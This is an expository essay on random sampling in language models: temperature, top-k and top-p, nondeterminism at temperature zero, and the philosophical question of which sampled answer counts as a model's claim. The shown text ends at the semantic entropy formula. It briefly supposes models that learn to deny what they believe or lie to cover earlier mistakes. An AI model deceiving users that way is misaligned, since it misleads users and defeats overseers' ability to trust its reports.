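# Stochastic sampling and which generated answer counts as a language model's claim

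## Why the same question gets different answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A separate step then picks one item, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and sometimes two of those answers cannot both be true. People who use or test these models still say that "the model" got a date wrong, contradicted itself or lied. When the answers conflict, it is unclear which of them such a statement is about.

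### From probabilities to an answer

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the loop that turns them into text. The model computes a distribution over the next token, a procedure called the decoder picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the loop with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw may return "David". The model then runs on the question plus "David", and the next draw may return "Fincher". Each draw narrows what can plausibly follow, so one unusual token near the start can lead to a very different answer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare this to a tree in which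 each possible token is a branch and a finished answer is a single path.

A sample here is one complete answer that the loop has produced. Resampling means independently generating further answers to exactly the same input. An example invented by Keeling and Street will serve throughout. Over 100 independent trials, a model answers "David Fincher" (correct) 40 times, "Sofia Coppola" 35 times and "Quentin Tarantino" 25 times.

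Reaching the count of 40 requires deciding which answers count as the same. "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" are different strings with the same meaning. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities of the different answers to one input, under stated sampling settings, with answers of the same meaning counted together. In the example, Fincher is the plurality answer, meaning the most frequent one, but no answer has a majority.

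### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The network's raw output is a score for each token, which engineers call a logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives it in the form that includes the temperature, *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and sharpens the distribution, while a temperature above 1 flattens it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes an equivalent method that needs no logits. It raises each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. As *T* approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the most probable token, and as *T* grows without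 limit, the distribution becomes uniform.

Suppose each director's name is a single token and the shares of 40%, 35% and 25% are the exact probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625. Dividing each by their sum, 0.345, gives about 46%, 36% and 18%. At temperature 2 we take square roots instead (0.632, 0.592 and 0.5), and the shares become about 37%, 34% and 29%.

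Temperature alone leaves every token some chance of being drawn, even an absurd one. Two other settings remove the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*, so it keeps more candidates when the probability is spread over more tokens. With *k* = 2, or with *p* = 0.7, Tarantino drops out of the example. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one, which is the limit of sampling as temperature approaches zero.

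| Setting | Fincher | Coppola | Tarantino | Chance that two samples conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 66% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 63% |
| Temperature 2 | 37% | 34% | 29% | 66% |
| Top-k with *k* = 2, or top-p with *p* = 0.7 (temperature 1) | 53% | 47% | 0% | 50% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the temperature hardly helps, since two samples still name different directors more than six times in ten. Greedy decoding removes the conflict, but it also hides the division. Someone who reads "Fincher" a hundred times in a row cannot tell whether the model gave that name a probability of 40% or 99%. The correct answer also leads only narrowly here. If Coppola had had the 40%, greedy decoding would have returned the wrong name every time. A real set of 100 trials with these counts would not establish which name was more probable,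 because the gap between Fincher and Coppola is five percentage points and its standard error is almost nine.

When an answer spans several tokens, greedy decoding may not return the most probable complete answer, because it picks the most probable next token at each step. For example, a model might assign the first token "David" a probability of 0.45, "Quentin" 0.30 and "Sofia" 0.25. After "David" it gives "Fincher" 0.6 and "Lynch" 0.4, while the other two first names each have only one continuation. Greedy decoding returns David Fincher, whose overall probability is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, but Quentin Tarantino, at 0.30, would appear most often over many samples. The answer at temperature zero can therefore differ from the plurality answer.

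### Why temperature zero still varies

According to *The Token Not Taken*, greedy decoding is in principle deterministic when the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment are all fixed. Ordinary commercial services do not keep the numerical environment fixed.

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. A language model's computation consists largely of long sums. If the order of addition changes, the logits shift slightly, and if the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, the shift can reverse their ranking, so that the model picks a different token and continues from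 a different text.

The order of the sums can change between two identical requests because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size rises and falls with the load, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) pointed to the scheduling of parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) as what determines the order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the paper and disputes this part of its explanation. A model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first, and a server that processes exactly the same batch again gets exactly the same numbers.

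To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions at temperature zero from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, each 1,000 tokens long and all from the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in 8. When the engineers replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. Deterministic generation was slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds and the faster of two deterministic versions took 42.

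The count of eighty texts from a supposedly deterministic procedure is a count of distinct strings, and different strings can make the same claim. The texts don't disagree where they first diverge, because Queens is part of New York City. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) took 50 outputs for each of its test items with greedy decoding and found differences in wording about 1% to 7% of the time. Once a language model judged which outputs were equivalent, more than 99% agreed. On other tasks the content does change. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports 13 runs at temperature zero in which four models had to identify the faulty lines in a program. The set of lines they named, and therefore their answer, differed between runs in 42% to 65% of cases on one benchmark and in 71% to 87% on another.

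Long chains of reasoning make the problem worse. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models with greedy decoding under 12 hardware set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in a common 16-bit format, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In one pair of runs, the most likely next word changed even though the preceding text was the same. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the second "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words moved by almost six points, which is more than Fincher's five-point lead over Coppola.

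The researchers chose that pair as an illustration, and most tokens are not nearly so closely matched. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation and grammar, fairly describes the practical effect of temperature zero as a large reduction in variance, with the remaining variation confined to the few items where the model's leading options are almost equally likely. Those are also the items where it is hard to say what the model claims.

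Later work supports the explanation about batches. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU, with 70 prompts that asked whether public documents on blood glucose meters satisfied a given requirement. Eight senders working in parallel submitted the full set of prompts five times. With batch invariance switched on, each prompt produced the same output all five times, for 350 outputs in total. With it off, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict on 5. Moving a larger set of assessments to a different type of GPU changed 30 of 650 verdicts, even with identical prompts and batch invariance on, so this repeatability holds only within a given class of hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes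 a system designed to remove the dependence on hardware as well.

### What users of current models can still set

Many leading models no longer let users set the temperature to zero. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists the same three settings as no longer supported starting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Suzuki found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the temperature setting, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines keeps full control of these settings.

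These restrictions affect how one should read the research. Suzuki also sent the 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments, covering seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through two routes each, five times a day on two consecutive days. Every deployment varied its output on at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. In one case Claude Opus 5.5 received the same request five times on the same day and answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. It would be a mistake to file this under nondeterminism at temperature zero. Eight deployments had rejected the setting and ran at their default sampling, and the four from Google had ignored it. The one model that did run at temperature zero without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 4 prompts through Anthropic's own interface and on none through Amazon's. (Suzuki's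 employer sells a deterministic alternative, and the study did not check which verdicts were right.)

Some interfaces accept a setting but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a June 2026 request to GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5, which the model does not support. The request returned a normal answer with no error message, whereas OpenAI's own interface refuses such requests. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the temperature has no effect on its reasoning model. Researchers may therefore report "temperature 0" in good faith when they measured default sampling.

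OpenAI's guide also tells developers to stop requesting log-probabilities, which show how the model weighted possible next tokens, whenever reasoning is on. Resampling is then the main way for outsiders to estimate the model's answer distribution. Even when token probabilities are available, they reveal less about a reasoning model than the *Fight Club* arithmetic suggests. Such a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and may settle on a director there, before it reaches the name in its answer. Its answer distribution is therefore an average over many possible chains, which can't be read from a single softmax.

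### Resampling, rewording and pushing back

People say that a model "changes its answer" after doing several different things to it, but only resampling the same input shows how the model's answers to that input are distributed. Rewording the question changes the input, so the model computes a new distribution. For example, it might name Fincher in 40% of samples for "Who directed *Fight Club*?" and in 70% for "Name the director of the 1999 film *Fight Club*". If each wording is sampled only once, a difference between the two answers could come from the wording or from random sampling, and there is no way to tell which.

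A careful study therefore repeats every wording many times. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked each model 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times in identical wording, then asked five variants of each question 30 times, for 5,400 responses in all. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough comparison of the variation from exact repeats and from altered prompts, although it tested older, smaller models and counted distinct wordings without checking whether the answers disagreed. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats, against 57% with altered prompts. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

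Pushback can also change the answer. When a user replies "Are you sure?", the model's first answer and the user's doubt both become part of the input to the next one. A model that then switches from Fincher to Coppola may be deferring to the user, or it may have drawn a different name from a distribution that was already split between the two. To test this, one can resample at the same point in the conversation, both with the challenge and with a neutral follow-up. Many chat interfaces have a button that regenerates the last reply, which resamples it with the rest of the conversation held fixed. Shanahan and colleagues describe doing this in a game of twenty questions. When the user gives up and asks which object the model had in mind, the model names one that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits them equally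 well. This shows that no object had been fixed at the start, or at least not one that constrained the final reply.

### Assertion, belief, credence and lie

An assertion, or claim, is a speech act that presents something as true and commits the speaker to it. Someone who reads a sentence aloud from a novel, or lists an option to consider, asserts nothing. A belief is the state of taking something to be true. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, between 0 and 1. For example, a person who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not has a credence a little above 0.5 that it will rain. Reading the 40% share as a credence of 0.4 that Fincher directed the film needs an argument, and Keeling and Street themselves doubt that such measurements are reliable.

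A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that the hearer will believe it. Honesty therefore depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's belief, while accuracy depends on whether that belief matches the facts. A person who sincerely thinks Coppola made *Fight Club* and says so is honest but wrong. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish between saying something false in good faith, deceiving deliberately, and making things up without intending to mislead. They held that only making things up applies directly to dialogue agents, since they thought it made little sense to speak literally of an agent's beliefs or intentions. They were writing in 2023 about models before fine-tuning, and whether their conclusion applies to today's assistants is open to dispute.

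For the model that says Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 and Tarantino 25, there are four main candidates for what it claimed:

- Each delivered answer, meaning each answer that a user or another system actually receives, is a claim of its own, so a user who reads "Coppola" has received a false claim whatever the other 99 trials produced.
- The claim lies in the answer distribution as a whole, and the model's position is something like 40% Fincher, 35% Coppola and 25% Tarantino.
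- The claim is the most frequent answer, or the one that stays stable when conditions change, which is how systems that take a vote among samples treat it.
- No single speaker stands behind the hundred answers, either because different samples voice different characters or because nothing in them amounts to an assertion at all; *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) observes that sampling can yield inconsistent answers to one question that no sensitivity to context explains.

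## The view that each delivered answer is a separate claim

On the simplest view, each answer delivered to a user is a separate claim by the model. If one user asks who directed *Fight Club* and reads "Sofia Coppola", and another asks a minute later and reads "David Fincher", the model has made two claims, the first false and the second true. On this view, the shares of 40%, 35% and 25% only describe how often the system gives each answer.

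The view rests first on the idea that an assertion is an event in which someone addresses a sentence to someone else at a particular time. A person who hesitates between two names and then says one has asserted only that one, however close they came to saying the other. In ordinary use, a user sends the question once, so the other 99 trials never take place, and a system cannot have said something it never generated. An answer that a voting procedure generates and then discards does not count either, because it never reaches the user.

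The view also rests on what hearers do with the words they receive. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, stresses that an assertion commits the speaker to a particular person. In his example, someone who tells another person that a bank opens on Sundays owes that listener a true statement. If the listener finds the bank shut, it doesn't help that the speaker told ten other people the right hours. Löhr also draws on the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a conversation has a score, a running record of who has said what. "Coppola" goes on the score of the first user's conversation and "Fincher" on the score of the second.

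The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that more matters than the words a reader receives. Two people might publish identical texts after different thought processes, and a reader could have good reason to treat the texts differently. This is right about trust, because someone who learns that "Fincher" had only a 40% chance of appearing should check it. But the 40% figure bears on how reliable the statement is, and the statement is still that Fincher directed the film. The essay also holds that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it. That is harder to answer, because it is unclear what a chatbot could stake.

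### Whether chatbots assert anything

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, examine the thesis that chatbots built on language models can make assertions and that some of their present output qualifies. They give three reasons to take it seriously:

- Chatbot answers often inform people, and informing people is arguably part of their function. People go on using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough.
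- Chatbots seem to perform different kinds of speech act. They ask, warn, recommend, quote and pretend. A false sentence in a story that the user requested worries nobody, while the same sentence in reply to a factual question does, and this contrast presupposes that some outputs present things as facts.
- Chatbots behave much as people who assert things do. Listeners expect a speaker to defend a claim against reasonable challenges, explain the grounds for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and retract it if it proves unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all of this to an impressive degree, though imperfectly.

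The first two reasons apply to each sampled answer separately. A false answer can have the function of informing, just as a stopped clock still has the function of telling the time, so "Coppola" is still a claim even though it is wrong and "Fincher" comes up more often. All hundred answers also respond to the same factual question, and each presents a name as fact. The third reason, however, concerns conduct over a stretch of conversation, which a regenerated answer interrupts.

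Williams and Bayne also set out four objections to the idea that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots may not understand what they write, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to keep track of what their hearers think, and may not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots make proto-assertions. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo, but with a weaker grasp of the words, the listener and the rules. They place chatbots in the same intermediate region, with a different mix of abilities. Green and Michel, whom they quote, doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since promising and betting seem to be all or nothing. The toddler example is a good reply, because it is hard to believe that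 a child learns to assert all at once.

If the verdict is right, each delivered answer is a proto-claim. It falls short of a full claim because the system's capacities are limited, and they are equally limited whichever name it produces. The system therefore asserts the 25 answers that name Tarantino to the same degree as the 40 that name Fincher.

Almotahari (2025) gives a stricter account in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He reserves "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge cooperatively, as people do at their best. Cooperation requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of the other person's goal in the conversation and act accordingly. People owe this respect to anyone who shows it to them. Almotahari thinks that nobody owes it to present-day language models, and he concludes that they lack it and so cannot assert.

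Almotahari also considers the objection that an airport announcement has the same function whether an employee or a computer makes it, and that passengers learn the gate number either way. One might simply call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion". He answers that if quasi-assertion needs no cooperation, it is a fundamentally different way of passing on knowledge. That may be so, but the difference matters little for counting claims. If the computer announces gate 12 to one group of passengers and gate 40 to another, it has made two announcements, and at least one group may go to the wrong gate.

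### Sanctions need a record of many answers

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for anything that can assert. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, roughly the function of being true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only been pre-trained to predict text fails the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for staying grounded in sources, may meet it, but they fail the second, which Butlin and Viebahn derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms.

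Williams and Bayne, who discussed the argument before its publication, report three conditions for sanction:

1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility. Chatbots meet this condition, because people can keep track of how reliably a chatbot gets things right and how consistent its answers are.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this tracking. Some chatbots may meet it, because human ratings of their answers shape their behaviour during training.
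3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Here Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail, since there is little reason to suppose that they are conscious or care about anything.

To motivate the third condition, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. It meets the first two conditions, yet it seems wrong to say that anyone has sanctioned it. Williams and Bayne accept the example but draw a milder conclusion. Chatbots can also, to some degree, explain and defend what they say and switch to another kind of speech, which the thermometer cannot do. Williams and Bayne would expect a proto-asserter to have a mixed result on sanction.

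The first condition counts somewhat against the view that each answer is a separate claim, because one delivered answer cannot establish a reputation. A user who asks about *Fight Club* once and reads "Fincher" has a record of one correct answer out of one, from a system that is wrong 60% of the time on this question. Somebody would have to check many answers to learn that. The record also depends on the sampling settings, since with greedy decoding the same network would name Fincher every time and always be correct. Credibility therefore belongs to a system as someone has set it up to run, not to the network weights alone.

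A speaker's reputation depends on its whole record, but that does not make the record the claim. A court judges a witness's credibility by everything he has said, and still asks whether each statement was true. However, anyone who accepts Butlin and Viebahn's account needs a speaker that lasts longer than a single answer, because otherwise there would be nothing to have the reputation.

Perhaps the speaker is a person or organisation, and the chatbot is only its proxy. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, so that she speaks but he is responsible for what she says. They object that nobody fills the father's role in an ordinary exchange with a chatbot, since no human chose or approved the sentence. They make an exception for a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and endorses the output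 in advance. Even then, each delivered answer is a separate claim. If the system tells one driver that a turn was legal and another that the same turn was not, the department has made both claims.

### A standard for single statements

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) set aside what AI systems believe and ask which statements they should avoid. Their main standard is that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. To judge how likely a statement is to be false, evaluators may use everything known, including facts discovered after it was made. To judge whether a system could have recognised the problem, they consider what information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the topic and how strict the field's standards are.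 One method is to compare the statement with what other AI systems built for similar purposes say in the same situation. The reason the system made the statement does not affect whether it counts as negligent.

If nearly all comparable systems name Fincher, "Sofia Coppola" is a negligent falsehood. The developer cannot excuse it by saying that the draw was unlucky, or that the model names Fincher more often than anyone else. Evans and colleagues would also weight each reading of an ambiguous sentence by how likely a listener is to take it that way, because the standard is meant to prevent listeners from being deceived.

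The comparison is harder when the other systems also sample. A rival that says "Coppola" in 5% of its answers might happen to say it the one time an evaluator asks. A fair benchmark therefore needs repeated draws, even when the evaluator is judging a single statement.

Evans and colleagues also judge whole systems, by how often they state negligent falsehoods on average and by how bad the worst ones are. In their example, a system goes wrong on 1 input in 1,000, so a test needs thousands of inputs to measure the rate. That average is over different inputs, but random sampling also makes the answers to a single input vary. A system that always gets the same one of 1,000 questions wrong has the same average rate as a system that gets every question wrong once in 1,000 draws. The first system gives a falsehood to everyone who asks that question, while the second occasionally gives one on any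 question.

### Keeping and withdrawing a claim

Suppose the user reads "Fincher", regenerates the reply, and reads "Sofia Coppola". Regenerating only resamples the same input, so the model produced the second answer without the first in its input. The model therefore can't be standing by the first answer when it gives the second. It can't be retracting the first answer either, because retracting a claim requires identifying and withdrawing it, and "Sofia Coppola" doesn't refer to any earlier claim. Even if the second answer had also been "Fincher", the model would have made the same claim twice without standing by the first.

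Retraction works better within a conversation. Löhr imagines an assistant that says a film starts at 8 pm and apologises when the user reports that it did not. The apology refers to a statement earlier in the same text. *beyond bullshit* reproduces a real exchange with Microsoft Copilot in which the earlier answer was not in the conversation. The user opened by saying that an answer Copilot had given "the other day" was wrong and had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been. A user who had made up the whole story could well have received the same reply. The apology did not withdraw any claim, because Copilot could not identify the answer it was apologising for.

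One response is that a chatbot's commitments end with the conversation. If a commitment lasts only while the system can consult a record of it, how long it lasts depends on how the system is built. The companion app Replika, according to Löhr, remembers what a user has been talking about, so its commitments would outlast those of a chatbot without memory. But a company could then release its chatbot from every commitment by deleting the logs, which is hard to accept. If the speaker in Löhr's example forgets having said that the bank was open, the speaker can no longer honour that commitment, but the listener who relied on it is still entitled to complain on finding the bank shut. The user who read "Fincher" last week should be entitled to complain too.

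It is less clear to whom the user should complain. Löhr calls this a responsibility gap, because the user wants to hold someone responsible for the false assertion, but the chatbot seems incapable of being held responsible and nobody else seems accountable. He would rather broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots than conclude that they do not speak. The comparison with forgetting also assumes that one speaker gave both answers. Anyone who counts each conversation instance as a separate speaker will deny that the second is responsible for what the first said.

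The user who sees both names has received two incompatible claims. Whether they came from one speaker depends on what she thinks she is talking to. A customer who phones a help desk twice and gets opposite advice from two clerks will say that the help desk told her two different things, although neither clerk contradicted himself. Evans and colleagues make a similar comparison to a spokesperson who sincerely says something that others in her company know to be false. People might say that the company lied even though she did not. Their standard could make a developer accountable when the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood. Treating the deployed chatbot as one source with one name fits how people use it, and on that reading one speaker told the user both things.

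Her request for another answer complicates the case. Chat interfaces usually continue from whichever reply is displayed, so "Fincher" drops out of the model's context while the user still remembers it. The two replies then look more like successive drafts than like testimony followed by a reversal. I would not put much weight on this, since a user who had stopped at "Fincher" would have taken it as the answer, and pressing a button later cannot change what she was told. If two users receive one name each, neither has heard anything inconsistent, and they discover the conflict only if they compare answers.

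### The objection from chance

The model assigned probabilities, and a random draw picked "Coppola". It may seem that the model didn't say "Coppola", just as a person doesn't say "six" when a die lands on six.

Taken literally, the objection rules out too much, because it implies that the model did not say "Fincher" in the other conversations either, since the same kind of draw produced that answer. It also implies that switching to greedy decoding, which involves no draw, would turn the same sentence, from the same network and in reply to the same question, into an assertion. The die is also a poor comparison, because its faces have nothing to do with the question. "Coppola" came up in 35% of answers because the network gave it a substantial probability as a reply to this question, and a different network might almost never produce it.

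A better version of the objection concerns intention. Williams and Bayne describe ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants have said nothing, because they did not intend to produce speech. The model may not have favoured Coppola over Fincher before the draw, so one might say that it did not intend "Coppola" in particular. But Williams and Bayne cite some evidence that models have states resembling intentions. Todd and colleagues found patterns of activity inside language models that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt the task by manipulating them. If something similar happens in the *Fight Club* case, the model is set to name a director in all hundred trials, and chance determines only which one. The draw would then affect what the model claims, but not whether it makes a claim. People who blurt out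 one of two names on the tip of their tongue are in much the same position, and we still count them as having said it.

In extreme cases, such as sampling at a very high temperature, the output depends almost entirely on chance and hardly at all on what the network computed. Evans and colleagues remark in a note that if a system malfunctions and produces random output, its beliefs need not explain that output. Random text that happened to read "Sofia Coppola" would be more like the case of the ants than like an answer.

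### Rare answers, and the difference between saying and holding

Suppose the model names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* 999 times in 1,000 and Coppola once. It seems unfair to report that the model claims Coppola directed the film. That complaint is reasonable if "the model claims" describes a standing position, because one answer in a thousand is very poor evidence of that. But the phrase is ambiguous. It can also mean only that the model said so, which a single delivered answer is enough to make true. Holding that *p* takes something more lasting than saying it, since a person can say *p* through a slip without ever holding it.

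Keeping the two apart answers the objection without dismissing the rare answer. If a million people ask this model the question, about a thousand will read "Coppola", and it makes no difference to them that they were unlucky. By the standard of Evans and colleagues, the rare falsehood may even be easier to condemn than a common one. If a model gives the right name 999 times in 1,000, that is strong evidence that an AI system could have recognised the other answer as false. The evidence is weaker when the model gives the right name 40 times in 100, because some of the 40 may be lucky guesses.

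Follow-up questions are one way to test whether a model stands by its answers. Evans and colleagues propose that users question a system about its earlier statements, a procedure they call truthfulness amplification. They concede that it may be infeasible to rule out negligent falsehoods in the worst case, and suggest the weaker requirement that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. A model that outputs "Coppola" by a rare draw and corrects itself when the user asks about the director's other films meets this requirement. The method is most useful if errors on different questions are at least partly independent. If each answer is independently wrong one time in a thousand, both are wrong one time in a million. But within a conversation, the first answer is part of the model's input when it generates the second. If the model simply continues from "Coppola", both answers are wrong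 one time in a thousand, and the user learns nothing new from the follow-up.

Another way is to look inside the model. Williams and Bayne cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne take this as a sign that the models have states at least somewhat like beliefs. Such a state could stay the same while the sampled names vary, and then the user who read "Coppola" would have received a claim that the model made but did not hold.

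## The view that the claim lies in the distribution of answers

A single answer doesn't show how likely the model was to name someone else. Ye and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, compare models to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty. If the claim lies in the distribution, the model's position on who directed *Fight Club* is the whole distribution of 40% Fincher, 35% Coppola and 25% Tarantino.

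How the system works gives this view some support, because what the system has learned about films shapes the probabilities, and the random draw adds no knowledge. An answer's frequency also behaves like a degree of confidence, since more frequent answers tend to be right more often.

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is "40% confident", they generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for a statistic about its outputs. Many of these researchers want to train honest models, and for that purpose it matters whether the numbers reflect an internal state. Lin and colleagues pointed out that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

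### Credence as a tendency to say yes

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give an exact definition of credence for a language model, starting with what counts as a belief. Falsity alone makes a belief defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. They argue that a model with only pre-training generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world, because the function of those states is to help predict text. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new function, and they may then count as beliefs. Internal states may also count as beliefs in models that perceive the world through a camera, or whose developers chose the training text for its truth.

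To measure how strongly such a model believes a proposition *p*, they ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and look at the probabilities of the possible replies. The assent probability, *as*(*p*), is the total probability of all replies that amount to yes, including "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". The dissent probability, *ds*(*p*), is the total for replies that amount to no. The credence is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

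Dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent removes the effect of evasive replies, such as a statement that an AI model cannot address the issue. Suppose a model assents with probability 0.54, dissents with probability 0.18 and evades with probability 0.28 when asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Its credence that he did is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18), or 0.75.

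The definition also excludes comments on the model's own certainty. Hofweber and colleagues treat "I am quite sure that *p*" as an assent to *p* plus a remark about the speaker, and they count only the assent. They want to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, which would be partly circular if those expressions helped determine the credence.

They call the result revealed belief because it comes from how the model answers, and they accept that the definition fails for a model that can lie. If a model believed Fincher was the director but had learned to deny it, the definition would assign it a low credence that he was. When the same answers determine both what a model says and what it believes, a systematic lie looks just like a sincere mistake, which seriously limits the definition's use for judging honesty.

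### Coherence

A set of beliefs is logically incoherent if it includes both *p* and its negation. Probabilism is the similar requirement that credences obey the axioms of probability, so that the credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues argue that these norms don't apply to a purely pre-trained model, because it learns from text full of contradictions and its task is to model that text. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness is subject to them, since the world contains no contradictions.

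The argument for probabilism uses the Brier score, which measures how far a set of credences is from the truth:

$$BR(cr) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(tv(p_i) - cr(p_i)\right)^2$$

Here *tv* is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that Fincher directed the film and also 0.6 that he did not. Its score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50, which is better in either case. The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better in every case.

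The 40/35/25 split necessarily follows this rule, because shares of a single total add up to 100%, but credences found by asking separate yes-or-no questions can break it. Asked about each director in turn, the same model might have credences of 0.75 in Fincher, 0.6 in Coppola and 0.5 in Tarantino, which add up to 1.85 although the film had one director. Anyone who says that the claim lies in "the distribution" therefore has to specify whether they mean the shares of names in reply to an open question or the credences found by asking separate questions.

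Such incoherence would also be hard to interpret. A fine-tuned model may be irrational, or it may still be reproducing its contradictory training text, as pre-training optimised it to do. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly synthetic text whose coherence they could control. They report that its internal probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was.

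### Measuring the spread with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how divided a model is on an open question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a test for what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model might give the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one sample and a similar but incorrect one in the next. The method has three steps:

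1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten, at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the implications.
3. Add up the probability of each group *c* and compute the entropy:

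$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c) \ln P(c)$$

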